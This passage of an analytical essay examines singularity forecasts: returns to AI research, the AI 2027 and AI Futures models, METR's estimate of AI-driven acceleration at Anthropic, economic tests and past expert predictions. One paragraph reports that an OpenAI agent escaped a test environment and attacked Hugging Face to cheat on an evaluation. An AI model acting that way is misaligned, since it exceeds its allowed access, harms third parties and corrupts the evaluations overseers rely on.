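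If r is below 1, there is no explosion, but progress can still be very fast for a while. Suppose software efficiency doubled once a year before automation and the first doubling afterward takes a month. If r is 0.8, each doubling then takes longer than the last, and the pace returns to one doubling a year after about fourteen doublings, or nearly five years. At the old pace, efficiency would have doubled only about five times in that period.

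### Ideas that get harder to find

The main evidence for low returns comes from economics. In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in many fields. Computer chips are their best-known case. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that chip capacity kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, despite an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, because companies put in far more labor and money. Productivity also fell in drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

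The model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so these figures are not in themselves evidence against an intelligence explosion, though they are often taken that way. Each doubling needs more effort than the last, whatever the value of r. An explosion fails only if the effort needed more than doubles each time.

The research needed for each doubling rose much more slowly for chips. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which makes 21.5 doublings, while research rose eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. The ratio gives an r of about 5, meaning each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the last. Chip research could never have run away by itself, because faster chips did not do the work of chip engineers. If they had, returns this high would have been more than enough for it to run away.

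An r of 5 for chips doesn't imply a similar r for AI software, where the value is harder to estimate. The number of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments have grown together, so the estimate depends on how much of the progress a forecaster credits to each. Returns may also fall once developers have found the easier improvements. Davidson wrote in November 2026 that recent evidence had made him think accelerating progress more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

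### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers as well as ideas, because they have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. A thousand automated researchers with only enough chips for a hundred may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The simple model can include this. Keep the supply of chips fixed, and suppose that the pace of research grows as S^α instead of S, where α is 1 if chips don't matter and 0 if extra researchers are useless without them. Each doubling then takes

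2^(1/r − α)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates only if α is above 0.83. If α is 0.5, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before, and returns that looked explosive no longer are.

*AI 2027* addresses this objection using answers from AI researchers who were asked how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing. According to the *AI 2027* entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, most said "somewhat faster", and these small gains compound into a takeoff lasting about a year. But α and r determine whether the gains compound, and an answer of "somewhat faster" is also compatible with an α too low for acceleration.

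METR found a speedup at Anthropic that came without faster growth in computing for training, so Davidson thinks extra research labor helps. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace, and the speedup doesn't show whether it will. Some improvements to AI may also appear only in larger training runs, so even very capable researchers couldn't find them without more chips.

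Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR did not rule out faster growth than usual in computing for experiments, as distinct from computing for a model's final training. He cites a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth of experimental computing would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. He thinks a company would be foolish not to give more chips to researchers who had become more productive. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for this reason, its record overstates what AI labor can do alone, which is what α is supposed to measure.

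### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast to combine trends with this feedback. In its scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast used several methods to date the arrival of a superhuman coder. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a length judged sufficient for such a coder, allowing for AI to speed up research along the way. Some simulations kept the doubling time constant. In others, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, so the horizon reached infinity at a finite date even without any speedup from AI.

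In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this part of the forecast, arguing mainly that the accelerating curve had little justification and largely determined the predicted date. To see how the curve does this in a simplified calculation, suppose that the first doubling takes five months and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours.

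| Horizon at the start | Months to target, constant doubling time | Months to target, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 | 37 |
| 1 second | 114 | 45 |

Assuming AI starts out 900 times less capable delays the predicted result by about four years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the accelerating one. All the doublings on the accelerating curve have to fit into 50 months, so choosing that curve mostly determines the date, and how good AI is today hardly affects it.

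Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the timelines model, conceded a few mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They rejected the conclusion that the forecast was worthless, arguing that even an imperfect model lets other people see and criticize its assumptions. Lifland had originally put the chance of an accelerating curve at 45 percent, not counting any speedup from AI. The curve could accelerate because long tasks may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks may require learning to plan.

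That argument is reasonable, but it is a guess about tasks longer than anyone has tested, and it could justify a 3 percent or a 20 percent reduction per doubling as well as 10 percent. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal that defends using such models, mentions that its writer had set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when running the code. The dispute was over a judgment that the measurements available in 2025 could not settle.

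The AI 2027 scenario has been more accurate than its critics might have expected, though it predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the project's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The gap is much wider for work inside companies, where Naam found that the tasks in the original scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI's and Google's systems were completing.

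### The AI Futures Model

The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, replaced its timelines model at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which represents more of the research process. It works in a loop:

1. AI and human programmers write code for experiments.
2. Coding labor and computing power together determine how many experiments researchers can run.
3. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much they learn from each one.
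4. What they learn makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. More efficient software and more chips produce a better AI, which then contributes more coding and better taste.

The main milestone on this path in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so useful that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. The last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

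A forecaster can't get a date from the loop without deciding how good an Automated Coder has to be. The original version used time horizons for this, a method its developers now say has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would. People also still disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons accelerates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and partly because he had cut the required horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

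In August the project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

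All three numbers are uncertain. Employees at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April. A METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the other numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives a year later, in May 2029, with a starting uplift of 1.2, and in the spring of 2030 with 1.04. With Kokotajlo's own starting point and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the project got from Anthropic's surveys, it arrives in November 2027.

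The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the results are not independent, because each method needs a threshold for the Automated Coder and the same people chose all three thresholds.

The authors' overall forecasts in August 2026, which include considerations outside the model, were far apart.

| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
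|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner than his colleagues do, although they built the model together and had the same data. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the disagreement that comes from outside the model to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents will progress.

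### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's work on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

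A speedup this large so soon was unlikely under the model. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 percent of the simulated futures had a speedup of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The updated forecast used only the futures that matched METR's estimate, and their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the median later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the futures that matched METR's estimate.

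Discarding futures that contradict the evidence is standard practice, but here it leaves a small set that the authors had thought improbable. If a model gives an observation a probability under 4 percent, the observation may be a surprise, the estimate may be wrong, or the model may be wrong in ways that also affect its later predictions. The authors looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain mistakes and that employees might overstate their own productivity. Their biggest source was METR's partly redacted assessment.

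Several of their simpler methods gave similar dates without any feedback. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and extending reported uplift exponentially gave one in mid-2028. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on the recent rate of progress. The feedback matters more for what comes afterward, when there is no trend to extend.

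In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Davidson was also less confident than the project that progress would keep accelerating.

### Measured and assumed inputs

A causal model has an advantage over a fitted curve because it also predicts intermediate steps. The August version of the AI Futures Model implied a probability for a certain speedup by November, so its developers learned within three months that the model was wrong in some way. A curve extended to 2028 would have given them less to check. The model also shows which measurements would change the forecast most, although many of them don't exist yet.

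| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its recent growth | METR's measurements on software tasks |
| Current coding uplift | Staff surveys and an experiment, with results from 1.04 to 4 |
| Horizon or uplift needed for an Automated Coder | The forecasters' judgment |
| Whether doubling times keep shrinking | Judgment, with little data |
| Returns to software research, r | Uncertain estimates from the past, assumed to hold later |
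| How far labor can replace computing for experiments | Researchers' guesses and indirect evidence |
| Whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else | Assumption |

The dates are most sensitive to some of the inputs with the weakest basis. Kwa pointed out that one of these, the rate at which doubling times shrink, can move the date by about two decades. The full model has 33 parameters, whereas METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight and leaves out time horizons. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see what drives the result, but the measurements are still missing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends that independent groups test influential models of this kind as thoroughly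 as climate models are tested.

The last row of the table gets less attention than it should. Tadepalli observes that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this step, because they think progress in other fields will require data that AI companies don't have and can collect only slowly, such as records of how skilled people handle work whose results take months to judge. Faster AI research at Anthropic, however well measured, is not evidence about how long collecting that data would take.

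## Signs that acceleration has already begun

Most forecasts of a singularity will be hard to check for decades, but the executives who said in 2026 that it had begun were making a claim about the present. If they are right, there should be signs of it in data on new companies, AI research and the wider economy.

### What the executives claimed

The statements that Kahn collected rest on such different ideas of the singularity that each needs its own test.

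| Speaker | Claim | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | Long-run trends turned sharply upward at the start of 2026 | Numbers of new firms and their revenue |
| Elon Musk | The world has "entered the singularity" | None, unless he says what should be different as a result |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI can now improve itself | The share of AI progress that is due to AI |
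| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI is speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace | The rate of discovery across many fields |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | None, unless he says what the summit is |

Altman, Clark, Hassabis, Musk and Stripe would all gain if investors and customers agreed that acceleration has begun. The four men help run companies that develop AI, and Clark spoke a month before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Stripe processes payments for AI companies. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that 88 percent of the firms on Forbes's list of fifty leading AI companies build on Stripe's platform. Stripe also told investors that staying private was the best structure for such a moment. These interests are a reason to check the evidence these people offer, but they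 also see unreleased models and private data, so their evidence should not be ignored.

Stripe offered the most data. Incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies, more than doubled from January. Sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 percent in a year, the company's biggest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

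National figures show a smaller change. An analysis of Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found a 20 percent jump in one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. Part of the doubling at Atlas therefore probably comes from the kind of founder who chooses Stripe. Business formation can also jump for reasons unrelated to a singularity. U.S. business applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, during the pandemic.

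Stripe tracks many figures, and executives who already believe something has changed are more likely to notice the ones that jumped. To avoid this selection effect, someone has to choose a figure before seeing the results and report it whether or not it moves.

The same problem affects striking events. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them, which fits Clark's description of people struggling to keep pace. But mathematics drew attention because its results were so dramatic. A yearly count of how many open problems had been solved, from a list drawn up in 2020 across ten sciences, would show whether other fields are moving as fast.

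Altman's statement in July came days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the attack. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the analyst Brian Jackson objects that the models were still doing a task people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman had argued in 2025 that the singularity would be gradual and that people would come to see each new ability as routine. On that view, almost any advance counts as a sign of the singularity, and it is hard to say what would be evidence against it.

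### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Altman's claim that AI can improve itself has the best outside evidence, although the evidence comes from a rival company. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

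METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is close to METR's overall estimate of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3).

The estimate depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR suggested that the figure fell either because Anthropic may have understated the abilities of its older models, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

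Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Unreleased internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck to progress.

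Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it also includes the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Even for the people who saw the redacted material, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

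Outsiders can therefore check the trend in public models and question METR's choice of baseline, but they can't verify the 80 percent figure or the finding that no bottleneck is near. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access in future because it had criticized redactions.

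An AI company doesn't always gain by exaggerating how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if the doubling is plausibly due to AI. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

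### Separating AI from computing power and staff

The cleanest way to measure AI's contribution would be to randomly assign some researchers to work without AI and allow the rest to use it. METR has run trials like this with software developers, but many now refuse to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported two other problems with the trials. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

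Asking people is easier but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

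Thomas Kwa tried to work from output instead. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, researchers' output then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83.

An eightfold increase in code raises output less than threefold because the other half of the job has not sped up. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and output rises 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5-fold.

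Researchers also need chips for experiments. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which both Kwa and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, use, combines the two:

speed of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

By Greenblatt's formula, with computing unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in labor speeds up progress 1.77-fold, and doubling the speed takes a 3.5-fold gain. Cotra estimates that the same doubling takes about a tenfold gain, almost three times as much. She reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. She assumes that labor and experiments are about equally important, so labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises her estimate to about ten.

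Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers more chips, and Greenblatt's formula can be used to estimate how much that would matter. If labor and computing for research both doubled, the formula would give 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, with labor responsible for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80 percent includes the effect of the extra chips, AI's own share is 55 percent of that, or 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half. However, his argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how much computing it used for experiments.

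Monthly figures for research staff and the computing power used in experiments would narrow the range considerably. If progress had doubled while both kept growing at their old rates, AI would be the most likely cause. Anthropic could also give each new internal model to half its teams a month before the others and compare how much the two groups achieve. Nobody would have to give up AI altogether, so developers who refuse to work without it would still take part.

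### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

AI research at one company could double in speed without visibly affecting economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what should appear in economic statistics before growth takes off. In his account, whether it takes off depends mainly on how easily computers and other capital can replace labor.

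Let K be the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. In the kind of model Nordhaus uses,

capital's share of income / labor's share = constant × (K/L)^ρ.

If ρ is above 0, capital replaces labor easily. As capital accumulates, it earns a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because it depends more and more on an input that the economy can keep producing more of. If ρ is below 0, labor becomes the bottleneck and its share of income rises, however cheap computers get.

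Even when ρ is positive, capital's share of income can take a long time to rise. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, and ρ is 0.2. For capital's share to reach 80 percent, the ratio of the shares must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. This requires capital per worker to rise by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776, which takes 94 years at 10 percent growth a year. If ρ is 0.5, capital per worker has to rise only 36-fold, which takes 38 years at the same rate.

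Nordhaus also looked for a shift in spending toward information goods and did not find one. As these goods get cheaper, they can come to dominate the economy only if people buy so much more of them that total spending on them rises. Most of his other tests were also negative. A few series were moving toward the levels associated with a singularity, but he estimated that they would take on the order of a century to get there.

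The table applies his main tests to American figures for 2025. The productivity and labor figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the investment figures from the economist Jason Furman.

| Series | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth keeps speeding up | Growth had slowed | Output per hour up 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter |
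| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100 percent | A slow rise | Labor's share at 53.8 percent, the lowest since 1947 |
| Information capital | Becomes a growing share of all capital | A slow rise | Investment in computing equipment and software at about 4 percent of output |

Productivity growth of 1.9 percent is slightly below the average since 1947. Nordhaus's theory predicts a fall in labor's share, but the fall began long before current AI. The share was about 63 percent in 2000. If it keeps falling by 0.4 percentage points a year, it will not reach 10 percent for more than a century.

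Investment is the strongest hint of change. Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. This overstates their effect, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP. Heavy investment also reflects what companies expect from AI, which may differ from what they get. All these figures describe the economy before the acceleration METR measured, so they are most useful as a baseline for 2026 and later years.

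AI companies' revenue, a more recent series, does show accelerating growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth had.

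A total can accelerate in this way even if none of its parts do. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270, growing 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold. Nordhaus's singularity relies on the same arithmetic, with information capital as the fast-growing part. But information capital would have to become a large part of the economy to accelerate the whole, and in 2025 it was still far from that.

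### Gordon's argument from slow growth

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computers have already had their main effect on productivity growth. By his measure, total factor productivity rose by 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, as electricity, cars and running water spread. It then rose by 0.57 percent a year until 1994, by 1.03 percent a year over the next decade, as companies adopted the Internet, and by only 0.40 percent a year between 2004 and 2014.

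Computing became far cheaper over those decades, so cheap computing alone doesn't produce explosive growth. Gordon's explanation is that digital technology affects only a small part of life. People still need food, housing, transport and medical care, and information technology changed most of these less than electricity did.

Gordon's evidence is strong against forecasts that infer a singularity directly from computer prices. It is weaker against forecasts based on AI, because the computers of 2004 could not do a programmer's or a scientist's work. Gordon is also extrapolating from recent growth, and anyone who had done the same in 1910 would have failed to predict the half century that he considers exceptional.

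### Why a delay fits both accounts

AI has become much better at software and mathematics without a comparable change in the economy. People who expect a singularity say the economic effects are still to come, and earlier technologies did take decades to have theirs. As the historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central steam engine and its belts with separate motors and rearranged the work around them.

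Electricity did not lead to a singularity, so a delay is no evidence that one is coming. The early effects of AI can also look the same whether or not a singularity follows. Suppose that in one economy AI eventually raises output by 20 percent, and its use spreads along an S-curve, taking twenty years to go from 10 to 90 percent of firms. In another economy, AI's contribution to growth triples every five years without limit. The table gives AI's contribution in each economy, in percentage points of growth per year.

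| Year | Firms using AI, S-curve | Contribution, S-curve | Contribution, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 36% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 62% | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 83% | 0.6 | 19 |

For the first ten years the difference is at most 0.2 percentage points, far too small to see in productivity figures that often change by a full point from one year to the next, but by year 20 it is obvious.

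Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a version of the S-curve in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

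Their view fits the evidence so far, including METR's, since a company can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while the rest of the economy adapts slowly. But slow adoption elsewhere would barely slow a feedback loop within AI research. A few companies could run that loop with their own staff and chips, and they have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. If the loop led to an intelligence explosion, Nordhaus's series might not change until the explosion was well under way.

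The time new abilities take to come into use is therefore a useful sign to watch. If organizations set the pace, companies should still need years after each improvement in AI to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. AI that could do much of this work would shorten the delay with each generation, and productivity growth would keep rising after most firms had adopted it. Better results on open-ended work, such as choosing research projects or running a business for a year, would also count against Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account, and such results could appear long before any change in national productivity.

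## Expert forecasts and their record

When forecasters lack measurements, they rely on judgment, as members of the AI Futures Project did when they decided how capable an automated coder must be. Since the 1950s, people have also used judgment to predict when AI will match humans. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

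*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the median if a source reported several experts. If a predictor gave a date only for superintelligent AI, or for AI a little below human level, he used that date unchanged. He had to use judgment for some phrases. For example, "within thirty years", written in 2000, becomes 2015 if it describes a range, because that is the midpoint, and 2030 if it describes a deadline.

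The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common time frame was 16 to 25 years from when the prediction was made, given by 34 of the 95 predictions. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time frames were similar to those of the others.

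This pattern is a reason to distrust the reasoning behind the dates, but it doesn't make the latest dates wrong. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1970 was mistaken, but the same forecast made in 2010 points to 2030, which is still to come. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* also disputes the common view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. Apart from a few very early ones, predictions from different periods look fairly similar.

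Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to separate the two groups recorded how people reached their predictions. It grouped experts who gave only their intuition with non-experts who relied on experts, and put experts who gave reasons in the other group. Good, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by people's occupations.

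| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The AGI researchers' forecasts are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. This may have little to do with knowledge, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

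### Which predictions people write down

Published dates for the arrival of AI are a selected sample, because researchers who think nobody can predict the date usually write about something else. A researcher who expects AI in 2035 has a forecast to publish, and journalists have a reason to quote it.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI within thirty years, and the other 900 expect it much later or have no idea. Half of the first group publish a date, but only nine people in the second group do, and their dates are all more than thirty years away. A literature search would find 59 predictions, and 50 of them, or 85 percent, would be for human-level AI within thirty years, although only 10 percent of researchers expect it that soon.

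The database also had several entries for some people, so frequent forecasters counted more than once. Both effects make the cluster of dates around twenty years a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed, though neither explains why the dates cluster there.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall around each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later proposed a law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, that people predict such events for the latest possible date within their own lifetime.

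Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17 percent would fall in that window by chance if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, so the law fails in this strict form.

A looser version, in which people just hope to live to see the event, is harder to test. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AI in the usual twenty years will place it within her lifetime whether or not hope affects her forecast. Comparing age groups would be more informative, because if hope affects the dates, 70-year-olds should predict shorter waits than 40-year-olds.

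### Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil in 2026

Four of the best-known forecasters of a singularity gave dates that are now close enough to check. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Moravec made his forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988).

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Past, did not happen |
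| Moravec: personal computer with a brain's computing power | 2030 | Already met, by his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |
| Vinge: technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Past, too vague to score |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2023 | Missed, by his estimate of the brain |
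| Kurzweil: computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | Open, and vague apart from its computing threshold |

Moravec and Kurzweil made nearly the same hardware forecast, but Moravec's succeeded and Kurzweil's failed because they estimated the brain's computing power differently. Moravec put it at about 10¹³ operations per second, and Kurzweil used 10¹⁶. By Kurzweil's data, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023, which is ten times what Moravec's forecast required and a hundredth of what Kurzweil's did.

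Vinge's thirty-year forecast is hard to score because "technological means" could refer to chips that people had in 2023 but did not yet know how to use. His date range is easier to score because he said he would be surprised if AI surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030. AI did not surpass people before 2005, and in 2026 it outdoes mathematicians on some famous problems but fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If it has not clearly surpassed people by the end of 2030, his range will have been too early.

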